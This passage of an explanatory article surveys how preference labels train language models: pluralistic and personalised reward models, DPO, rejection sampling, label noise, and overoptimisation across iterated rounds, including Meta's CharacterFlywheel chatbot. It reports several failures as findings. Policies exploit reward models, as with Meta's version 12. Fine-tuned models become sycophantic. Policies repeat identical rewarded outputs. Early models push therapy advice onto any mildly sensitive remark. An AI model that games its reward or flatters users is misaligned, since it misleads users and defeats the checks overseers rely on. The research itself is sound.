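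Distributional reward models are worse at spotting ordinary disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how often a reward model would rate a randomly chosen pair of responses that annotators disagreed on as more divisive than a pair they agreed on. Guessing would score 50%. Standard reward models scored 40% to 49%, and the best distributional ones scored 62% on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. That is accurate enough to flag pairs for a person to read, but not to filter them automatically. The bottom-1% rule also penalises anything a minority dislikes, which is more appropriate for judging safety than for judging poetry.

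### Separate models for groups and for individuals

A developer can instead sort annotators into groups, by background or by their pattern of choices, and train a reward model for each group. The chatbot can then show several answers, use the model that fits the user, or choose a model at random. Random choice preserves variety but serves individual users badly. If the chatbot gave reply A to a random 55% of grieving users and reply B to the other 45%, only about half would get their first choice, and about a quarter would be religious users who got the secular reply they ranked last. Sorting annotators by country would help little when each country contains the full range of views.

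Personalised models go further and learn what each user likes. In *PRISM-X*, the best test so far, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to chat with four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. The pooled version was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings. The personalised version was too, but it also learned a short code for each participant, equivalent to ten tokens, which the system placed before the prompt. A third version received a written description of the participant, and the fourth was the unmodified model. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the personalised version 5.8 points above the unmodified model and the pooled version 4.3 points above it. The written description lowered ratings by 3.6 points, largely because it led to shorter answers.

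Training on a varied group of people therefore achieved most of the gain, and tailoring the model to the individual added about 1.5 points. That margin may be small because participants raised the same topics as two years earlier, in which case the pooled version was already partly tailored to them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics were the same but did not establish it. Both fine-tuned versions were also wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to act as a friend, and participants rated sycophantic answers higher even after the researchers adjusted for length.

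Reward models still predict individual tastes poorly. The best model in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) chose the answer that fitted a user's own criteria 75.94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward model scores correlated only weakly, at about 0.3, with human ratings of personalised answers. People also report their own preferences inconsistently. When PRISM-X participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, their ratings and rankings gave the same favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o, playing each participant from a profile and reading the same conversations, identified the favourite only 40% of the time, so simulated users cannot stand in for groups missing from the data.

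The main objection to personalisation is that it can reinforce what a user already believes. A tenant who thinks all landlords are thieves may give high ratings to answers that agree with him, and a model trained on his ratings would give him more of them. Halpern and colleagues cite calls to limit how far personalisation may go. The causes of disagreement suggest where to set that limit. Many disagreements come from differences over length, layout and technical level, which a developer can adapt to each user while keeping the facts and the safety rules the same for everyone.

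### Choosing the rule openly

If training on preferences is a form of voting, the developer can choose the voting rule on purpose. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed training losses that each correspond to a different classical voting rule. Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score for each answer and trains a policy whose answers, on average, win at least half of their comparisons against any other policy's answers. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy mixes the answers instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

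Nash learning has a strong theoretical guarantee. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit that a trained policy delivers. Let η measure how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. In Halpern and colleagues' analysis, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula, the worst-case distortion of ordinary reward learning grows at least in proportion to η when η is large. Nash learning limits it to about η/2, and no method that gets one comparison per person can do better. But a guarantee about averages does not protect a particular minority. In the example of the grieving user, Nash learning would always give reply A, the last choice of 45%.

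MaxMin-RLHF trains for the group that the policy serves worst, which would let a small group with extreme demands decide the outcome. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining preferences has every desirable property, so an explicit rule mainly makes the developer's choice visible and open to criticism. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions that some of this work is still in preprint.

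The public can also help to write the guidelines that annotators or AI judges apply. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues used public input to write the principles for training a language model. People's wishes for how AI should behave seem fairly stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions of good AI behaviour from two years earlier, 92% said the descriptions still reflected their views. Written principles do not remove disagreement, though, because contributors want different rules, someone has to combine them, and annotators still have to decide what to do when two rules conflict.

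Some preferences may deserve no weight at all. *Position* (2026), subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", argues that developers should first set a minimum standard that no vote can override, and accepts that this would rule out many preferences people hold. These would include the preferences of the Chatbot Arena voters who favoured answers endorsing invalid moral claims. A minimum standard would also protect the low-income student if it required the chatbot to mention help that a user badly needs. But at present, the developer usually writes that standard.

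## From labels to changed model behaviour

A preference label changes a reward model through the training loss, which is lower when the model gave the annotator's choice a higher probability. Written out with the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss on one pair is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

### How hard one label pulls

How strongly a label moves the scores depends on the slope of this loss. If the gap is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, the pull towards a wider gap is

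pull = 1 − sigmoid(gap)

In the deposit example, the untrained reward model scored answer A 0.5 points below answer B. The annotator chose A, so her label pulled with a strength of 0.62. Once training has put A 1 point ahead, the same label pulls with a strength of only 0.27. The pull falls from 0.88 when the annotator's choice is 2 points behind to 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.12 when her choice is 2 points ahead.

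A wrong label on a clear case therefore has a stronger pull than a correct one. If the reward model scores A 2 points above B and an annotator clicks B by accident, her label narrows the gap with a pull of 0.88, more than seven times that of a correct label on the same pair. If 12% of the labels on such pairs are wrong, the combined pulls of the wrong and correct labels cancel and the gap stays at 2. Reward models also tend to memorise mistaken patterns in noisy labels, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026).

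### Rejection sampling

The simplest way to use a finished reward model is to select good answers and train the policy to imitate them. For each prompt, the current policy generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the policy on the kept answers by minimising −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the policy assigns to the kept answer y given prompt x. After training, the policy tends to produce in one attempt the kind of answer that was previously the best of n.

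Selection can move the policy only so far. It makes any given answer at most n times as probable as before, and the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original policy has a limit:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16, the limit on KL divergence is about 1.8 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At that limit, the selected answers are typically about six times as probable as they were before selection. Raising n to 256 takes sixteen times as much computing but increases the limit only to 4.5 nats.

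Rejection sampling typically fails because none of the samples is good. If a tenth of the policy's answers ask where the tenant lives, 16 samples have an 81% chance of including at least one that does. If only one answer in a thousand asks, the chance is 1.6%. The method also favours answers that the reward model overrates, since it selects by score. The developer discards the losing answers, so the policy never learns from their flaws.

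### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning uses the low-scoring answers as well. It needs prompts, a reward model and a frozen copy of the starting policy, called the reference or π_ref. Training aims to maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty, whose strength is β. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the policy generates several answers to a prompt and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. Suppose four answers about the deposit score 1.3, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.75, so GRPO makes the first two more probable and the last two less probable, with larger changes for scores further from the average. The process then repeats with new answers from the changed policy. The older proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains an extra network to predict the expected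 score and limits the size of each update.

The best possible policy under this penalty has the form used earlier for the three jokes, but without the extra credit for familiar text:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

A 1-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of A against B by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

The best-known failure is overoptimisation, which the next section covers. A policy can also settle on one rewarding output and repeat it. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) found that some algorithms earned high rewards by repeating identical answers.

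### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims at the same π* without a reward model. Rearranging the formula above shows that β log(π / π_ref) can stand in for the reward, apart from a constant that is the same for both answers and so cancels out. If A is the chosen answer, the loss on a pair is

loss = −log sigmoid(β log[π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)])

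The developer supplies labelled pairs and a reference policy. Training computes how far each answer's probability has moved from the reference, then adjusts the policy to widen the gap in favour of the chosen answer. At the start the policy and the reference are identical, so the gap is zero and the pull towards the chosen answer is 0.5. If training doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, with β at 0.1, the gap is only 0.14 and the pull is 0.47. To reach a gap of 1, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must rise 22,000-fold, or about 5% per token over an answer of 200 tokens.

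For a given pair, the DPO loss changes only with the probability of the preferred answer A relative to the rejected answer B. It falls by the same amount whether A becomes ten times as probable and B stays the same, or A becomes a tenth as probable and B a hundredth. In the second case, the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. DPO also draws no new answers during training. If the pairs contain no really good answer, the loss gives no direct signal to make one more likely, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out.

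An uneven mix of comparisons can make DPO produce a worse policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a toy example with three answers worth 1, 2 and 0 points. The policy has a single adjustable parameter, which can make the first answer more probable only by making the second less probable. When 50 of 60 comparisons were between the first and third answers, DPO gave the second answer a probability of 21%, and the average reward was 0.895, compared with 1 if all three answers were equally likely. With ten comparisons of each pair, the second answer's probability rose to 48% and the average reward to 1.17.

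### Why a few thousand labels change millions of answers

The toy policy fails because one parameter controls several answers. This sharing also lets a label on one prompt affect others. For example, a reward model might score an answer by adding up its weighted features. If answer A asks for a missing fact and is laid out more plainly than answer B, one label for A raises the weights of both features. Those weights then apply to questions on any topic, including recipes and computer code.

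A language model can already have features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers before it is trained on preference labels. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, recorded the internal activity of language models as they processed both kinds of answer. The average activity differed between the two, even in models that had only been pretrained. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on this activity with 500 labelled pairs. On Anthropic's early data, the probe picked the preferred answer 57% to 62% of the time, close to the 63% rate at which annotators agree with one another.

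They used the probe to label up to 50,000 more pairs and trained chatbots on the result with DPO. In four of five models, this worked better than training directly on the 500 original labels, as judged by a language model. Direct training did better once it had somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels. Much of the benefit of a few hundred labels can therefore come from identifying a distinction the model already represents. The method may help less with unusual preferences. On the PRISM data, the distinction was clear in a pretrained model but faint or absent after its developer's standard fine-tuning.

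Annotators' biases towards incidental features pass easily to the final model by the same route. Suppose annotators choose the answer with bullet points in 60% of otherwise equal pairs. The reward model then learns a bonus of 0.41 for bullet points. If the starting policy used them half the time and β is 0.1, the best policy under the formula for π* uses them 98% of the time, even in kinds of text the annotators never saw, such as letters of condolence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a less visible case, prefix bias, in which the first words of an answer have too much influence on the choice.

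### The same path in an image model

For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a web app in which people typed a prompt, saw two generated images and picked the better one or declared a tie. They collected more than 500,000 choices on about 35,000 prompts and used them to train a scorer called PickScore, starting from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. PickScore predicted users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts.

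Most image generators of that time were diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean it up in steps. The probability they assign to a finished picture is hard to compute, so the DPO loss cannot use it directly. *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Wallace, Dang and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with a measure of how well the model removes noise. The method adds noise to both pictures in a pair and compares how accurately the current model and the reference model remove it. The loss falls when the current model improves on the reference more for the chosen picture than for the rejected one.

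Researchers trained the image generator SDXL on about 850,000 pairs of pictures from Pick-a-Pic, in which people had chosen the picture they preferred. On one standard set of prompts, people preferred the new model's pictures to the original's about 70% of the time. Training SDXL only to imitate the chosen pictures made it worse, because many of them came from weaker generators. The pairs still helped, because a comparison between two mediocre pictures can show which qualities people prefer.

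*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later brought reinforcement learning to a newer type of image generator. The method adds randomness to the generation steps so that the model produces varied pictures to compare. When the reward came from a program that checked whether the right objects appeared in the right numbers and places, accuracy rose from 63% to 95%. When the reward was PickScore and there was no KL penalty, scores rose but the pictures for a given prompt became nearly identical, much like the repeated text that Spangher and colleagues saw.

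### Comparing the routes on equal data

In the broadest comparison on human preference data, Spangher and colleagues at Google found no single best algorithm. They tested 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, using the same 2-billion-parameter starting models and data from Reddit summaries and Anthropic's early work. Imitating the best of n sampled responses, DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE, a simple older algorithm, were all among the best, but the more complex PPO was not. Small differences mean little because the judge was a language model that was right about 70% of the time, and it was used on only 200 prompts per algorithm. Their version of DPO collected new pairs during training, which should help with the gaps in a fixed dataset.

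Reinforcement learning did better than rejection sampling in a more tightly controlled test. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with rejection sampling on a synthetic counting task, using the same prompts and automatic checker for both. GRPO led by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points, depending on the prompts. Three rounds of rejection sampling closed only 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The result fits the idea that rejected answers carry useful information, but the experiment did not isolate that cause. A program that checks counts also gives a much cleaner signal than a reward model.

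Model size can reverse the ranking. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained models on school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems the models solved.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference | 38.7 | 85.8 |
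| A version of GRPO | 58.0 | not run |

None of the other 19 DPO variants Li tested on the smaller model was significantly better than the original. On general benchmarks outside mathematics, the smaller models scored within half a point of one another, whatever the method. The labels were based on correct answers, not people's preferences, so the table is weak evidence about which method best captures taste or tone.

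Having few labels is a reason to train a separate reward model instead of using DPO. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that a reward model only has to score a finished answer, whereas a policy trained by DPO must also represent, at every token, the value of what is likely to follow. In their idealised task, only k of d features affect the reward. With n labels, the reward model's error shrinks like k log d / n, and DPO's like d / n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO needs roughly 14 times as many labels to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

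The experiments used GPT-2 Large, a small, old model, with 1,000 to 9,000 labels. As the number of labels fell, the reward model outperformed the scores implied by DPO. But DPO did better when the reward model was weakened by freezing most of its layers. A developer with a few thousand labels and a capable reward model has some reason to prefer the two-stage route, though nobody has shown that the advantage holds for the largest models.

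### What label noise does to each route

Researchers usually study noise by reversing a random share of the labels. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, did this to three datasets and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on each. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which each model picked the preferred answer.

| Training data | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
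|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | 68.1 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 72.6 | 67.3 | 62.6 |
| Skywork, a carefully curated set | 83.9 | 69.4 | 60.6 |

The cleanest dataset suffered most, probably because the others already contained many errors. Zhang, Jing and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of the pairs in open datasets may have wrong labels, though some of these may reflect honest disagreement. Even random errors make a preference harder to detect. If careful annotators would choose A 60% of the time, reversing 20% of labels at random lowers A's share to 56%, and reversing 40% lowers it to 52%. To detect the preference as reliably as before, the developer would need about 2.8 times as many labels with 20% reversed and 25 times as many with 40% reversed.

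Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning both inherit the reward model's errors. Zhang, Jing and colleagues sorted the original pairs by how well a reward model fitted them during training, then trained policies against reward models built on different subsets. On harmlessness, with GPT-4 as judge, the policy based on the best-fitted half of the pairs beat the reference answers 64.3% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the policy based on the full dataset and 23.3% for one based on a subset of ambiguous pairs. Removing poorly fitted pairs can still discard correct minority labels, as described earlier.

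DPO trains the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model, and several studies find it fragile when labels are wrong. *CompassDPO* (2026) reversed up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found plain DPO highly sensitive to the errors. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), DPO and SimPO deteriorated fastest of the methods tested. But Zhang, Jing and colleagues saw only a small decline with 20% of labels reversed. DPO's win rate, counting ties as half, fell from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness. These studies used different models, datasets and judges, so they don't establish that DPO is more fragile than reinforcement learning.

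One simple defence is label smoothing, which treats each label as having a set chance of being wrong. In Galatolo and Beloucif's smallest model, DPO trained on the probe's imperfect labels won 17% of comparisons against DPO trained on the original labels and lost 63%. With strong smoothing, it won 24.6% and lost 32.8%, and most of the drop in losses became ties. Galatolo and Beloucif recommend IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between two answers instead of widening it indefinitely, as the method most tolerant of noise. But on two of their three datasets, IPO models trained on random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels at all five model sizes, so IPO may look tolerant partly because it learned little from the labels.

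A more ambitious defence is to look for wrong labels and reverse them. Xu and colleagues, for example, used altered labels to test RLTHF. Models trained on these labels with DPO beat their starting versions 55.7% of the time on Anthropic's early data and 60.2% on the Reddit summaries. A reward model that checks its own training data can reinforce its mistakes, so Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained two reward models together and had each select the pairs the other learned from. With 40% of labels reversed, average accuracy across their tests rose from 62.8% to 68.2%.

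There is also a limit to what any such method can recover from one label per pair. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a method that already knows the true gap d between two answers and must decide whether a label was reversed. If reversed and genuine labels are equally common, its error rate is at least

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

When 73% of people prefer the same answer in a pair, d is 1 and the method errs 27% of the time. To find every reversed label among 10,000, the method would need pairs with a d of about 9, where almost everyone would choose the same answer. On closer pairs, a developer has to pay for another label to find out whether the first is wrong.

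## What happens over repeated rounds of labelling and retraining

A second label can help settle a close pair, but labels on old answers cannot show how people would judge the new kinds of answers the policy has learned to write. Suppose the reward model has learned from examples like the deposit one that good answers ask for missing facts, and most of the answers it trained on asked at most one question. A policy trained against it might ask the tenant for his country, the date of his lease, the size of the deposit and the landlord's exact words before offering any help. The reward model may score this answer very highly because no annotator has rejected one like it.

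Labels on the new policy's answers can correct this. Further training then moves the policy away from those answers too, so the developer has to decide how much to train before collecting more labels.

### How far training can go on one set of labels

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of a policy's answers changes as training moves the policy away from its starting point. The experiment needed too many labels to collect from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human annotators. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, trained policies against the smaller models, and used the larger model's score as the true reward.

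The small models' scores kept rising during training, but the true reward rose and then fell. This is overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these formulas fitted the true reward:

Choosing the best of n answers: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains wear off. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, reinforcement learning reaches its highest true reward, about 1.8, at a distance of 4.5. The true reward falls to 1.35 at a distance of 8 and returns to zero at 12.2, where the policy is no better than before training. The small model's score rises steadily throughout, so someone watching only that score would miss the decline.

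Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall in true reward. If the model's score were the true quality plus independent noise with the same variance, only half of any rise in the score would be real, but the true reward would still go up. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to patterns that stop holding outside the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in every labelled pair, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers that are far too long.

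Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the problem, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. The KL penalty made the policy stop sooner but did not raise the true reward at any given distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

DPO is also prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods well. Correcting for length during training did not eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

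Gao and colleagues also worked out what repeated rounds should achieve. If the developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true reward becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

This is the same as adding up k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k. In the invented example, moving 12.2 in one round gains nothing, but covering the same distance in three rounds gains about 5.4. The formula assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. It also implies that adding rounds increases the gains without limit, and the paper that introduced it notes that it must break down at some point. The labels in that paper were also perfectly consistent, so the formulas leave out the gap between what annotators choose and what people really want.

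### Four rounds in a simulation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling and retraining. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating human feedback. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs in place of human annotators. The researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model on these labels, then trained a policy against the new reward model. They repeated most of the experiments with eight random seeds.

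They first compared training the reward model on the latest labels alone, on all the labels so far, and on a sample from every round that keeps the total constant. Training on all the labels worked best. By the fourth round, this method had four times as many labels as the other two, so some of its lead probably came from quantity. But fresh labels helped even without a larger total, since reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 pairs also led to much better policies in round four than in round one. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, the true reward of first-round policies became negative, while that of the fourth-round policies in this comparison stayed positive.

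Wolf and colleagues then varied the reward, training the policy against the newest reward model alone, the average or lowest score from all the rounds' models, or a single model made by averaging their parameters. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the parameters was not clearly better than using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, the average and lowest scores did much better and came close to the results of training on all the labels.

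Restarting the policy from the supervised fine-tuned model in every round was the most reliable choice. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, early damage carried over. These policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round from a point between the previous round's initial policy and its trained policy led to steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover. However, restarting from the supervised fine-tuned model discards the previous round's policy training and keeps only the labels.

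Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Average scores did not show part of this overoptimisation. When the researchers compared the full spread of scores, they found that the small and large reward models still diverged at large distances in the last round.

The simulation was very small, with a policy of 410 million parameters, and its stand-in annotator did not get tired or receive new guidelines. The first reward model was also trained on only 1,000 labelled instructions. Gao and colleagues saw almost no learning with that amount, so the experiment may exaggerate how badly a first round goes and how much later rounds help.

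### Early rounds at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its models roughly weekly. Crowdworkers compared answers from the best current policy. The team mixed these comparisons with the older ones, then trained new reward models and restarted policy training. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, the team gave crowdworkers several versions at once.

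An experiment by Bai and colleagues, which used human labels, gives good evidence that fresh outputs help. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. They trained another on the same number, split evenly among early models, models improved by rejection sampling, and models from the weekly updates. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The test covered only helpfulness.

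Data from later rounds was harder to learn from. A reward model trained on all three kinds of data predicted people's choices 74% of the time for answers from the early models, 70% for those from rejection sampling and 67% for those from the weekly updates. The better answers were probably harder to tell apart. Unfamiliar answers cannot explain the drop, since the reward model had trained on all three kinds. The drop casts doubt on the assumption that each new reward model is as good as the first.

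Bai and colleagues also saw overoptimisation in practice. Many of their earlier policies met anything remotely sensitive with the same exaggerated response, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. The team partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in training.

Meta collected labels in weekly batches for *Llama 2* (2023), which went through five versions and more than 1.4 million comparisons. Through the third version, each model learned only from the best outputs of the one before, and the third was worse at writing rhymes than its predecessors. *Llama 2* reports that adding the best outputs from all earlier versions solved the problem, but gives no figures. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ran six rounds and trained its reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO.

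### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta has since published a much fuller account. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The versions date from March 2024 to March 2025, and seven came before the public launch in July 2024. The goal was to increase engagement, meaning how often and how much people chat.

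Each round began with traffic from the current model. Meta filtered it for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and balanced the rest by language, purpose and conversation length. At least 10% of the sample had to be opening turns, and no single character could supply more than 3%.

Annotators either read finished conversations or chatted with a character themselves. They ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were, rewrote poor ones and flagged needless refusals and stock phrases. In separate sessions, they mildly challenged the model to see whether it stayed in character. Meta filtered out pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to score responses by those features.

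Meta trained two kinds of reward model on these rankings, both starting from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. One scores a single response, and Meta used it for reinforcement learning. The other compares two responses and picks the better one. Meta used both to evaluate new versions, because a flaw that a policy exploits in one may not exist in the other.

Meta also restarted the chat model from Llama 3.1 each time, much like the restarts in the simulation. It began with supervised fine-tuning, partly on high-scoring responses to recent user prompts. It then used a small amount of DPO to fix urgent safety and style problems, followed by reinforcement learning to increase engagement. For reinforcement learning, Meta first used a version of DPO that collects new responses during training, then changed to GRPO, which raised engagement breadth by 1.52% in a direct test.

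To test a new version, Meta typically served it to a random 10% of traffic for a week and kept another 10% on the current version. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in the week in which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all.

Depth can mislead unless it is read alongside breadth. Suppose 50 people send 2 messages each and 50 send 20 each, an average of 11. If a new version drives away 25 of the light users, breadth falls, but the average rises 27%, to 14, although nobody is chatting more.

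### Which versions raised engagement

The table shows the percentage change in engagement for the eight versions after the launch. It also shows how often the single-response reward model scored the new version's responses higher than the old one's, on prompts from users and on prompts from Meta's internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model, user prompts | Reward model, internal prompts |
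|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38 | +3.52 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| 9 | +1.73 | +1.38 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| 10 | +2.09 | +3.8 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| 11 | +4.47 | +18.2 | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| 12 | +0.05 | −2.9 | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| 13 | +2.12 | +19.4 | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| 14 | +8.8 | +11.2 | 68.1 | 57.3 |
| 15 | +0.41 | +5.0 | 55.7 | 50.3 |

Nie and colleagues report that 7 of the 8 versions raised engagement in both breadth and depth. Each measure rose in seven versions, but only six versions raised both, because breadth fell in version 8 and depth fell in version 12. In four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14), both gains were too large to attribute to chance. A one-week test is too short to show whether people keep chatting more after the novelty wears off. Some of the gain came from new features, such as a character that sends pictures without being asked.

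Version 12 appears to be a case of overoptimisation in a released product. It had the highest reward-model win rate on user prompts, 70.7%, and was the only version to reduce engagement depth. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy into responses the reward model could not judge reliably. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

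Their own figures give little support for that limit. They write that versions 13 to 15 kept to it, but version 14 won 68.1% on user prompts and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 was also above 65% and did very well. The difference between the two kinds of prompt is a more convincing warning sign, because it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. Still, a single failure is not enough to set a reliable limit for either measure.

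Before launch, when Meta had no public traffic, people compared each version with the previous one. Versions 3 to 7 each won only 50.2% to 52.5% of these comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the five small gains would add up to a 56% win rate for version 7 against version 2. Over the same period, the model's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 38.5% to 46.2%, which implies a similar gain. Small improvements can therefore accumulate over several rounds, even when each one is barely detectable.

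### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

Nie and colleagues tested four reward models on four batches of labels from late 2024. Each reward model had trained on all the labels up to a certain date. The table gives the percentage of pairs from finished conversations for which the reward model picked the response annotators preferred. Guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on labels up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
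|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September reward model lost most of its advantage over guessing within a month. It did even worse on live chats, where its accuracy fell from 60.8% on its own batch to between 50.0% and 51.3% on later batches. New labels restored accuracy each time, with almost no loss on older batches. Nie and colleagues credit this to guidelines that hardly changed, which kept old and new labels consistent.

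The figures do not show how much of the ageing came from changes in the policy. Version 10, which introduced the unprompted pictures, came out a week after the September batch, so users and annotators may have been judging a different kind of conversation by October.

Prompts go out of date as well. Meta trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. In an A/B test, the model trained on the latest prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher engagement breadth. Each prompt includes the conversation so far, with the model's earlier messages, so old prompts train the model to continue conversations it would no longer have.

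To find hard prompts, Meta first looked for those whose responses had low average scores from the reward model, but it gave lower scores to long conversations in general. As a result, role-play and romantic prompts appeared four times as often as they should have. Picking prompts whose responses varied widely in score worked better.

### One label or three

Meta had three annotators judge each pair in a sample of user traffic, then trained reward models on different selections of those labels. The table shows the single-response reward model's accuracy in percent.

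| Training labels | Tested against one random label per pair | Tested on unanimous pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| No training on this sample | 59.0 | 66.8 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0 | 70.9 |
| All three labels, including conflicts | 58.9 | 70.6 |
| One random label per pair | 60.2 | 71.0 |

Training on one label per pair worked as well as training on unanimous labels, at a third of the labelling cost. Single labels were nearly useless for testing, because their noise hid an improvement of about four points. A developer with a fixed budget could buy single labels for training and reserve triple labels for a smaller test set. Nie and colleagues caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement, because their annotators judged only how engaging a response was.

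### Why Meta did not train directly on users' reactions

Meta also trained models to predict how users would react to a response. These reactions included a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a heart, written feedback, and continuing the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the thumbs-up and continuation signals largely agreed with the reward model, but Meta used them only to help choose responses for supervised fine-tuning, not as the reward in reinforcement learning.

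Nie and colleagues give four reasons. Users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and click it on the final answer, so a model trained on clicks favours long answers over questions. In the deposit example, it would learn to penalise the useful question of where the tenant lives. Users also tend to click at the end of a chat, when people are thanking each other and saying goodnight, which teaches the model to reward flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can predict a reaction from the activity without judging the response. Finally, the model can rely too heavily on the user's mood earlier in the conversation, which the latest response did not cause.

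Using the signals only for selection limits the damage, but does not remove the bias.

### What built up over the rounds

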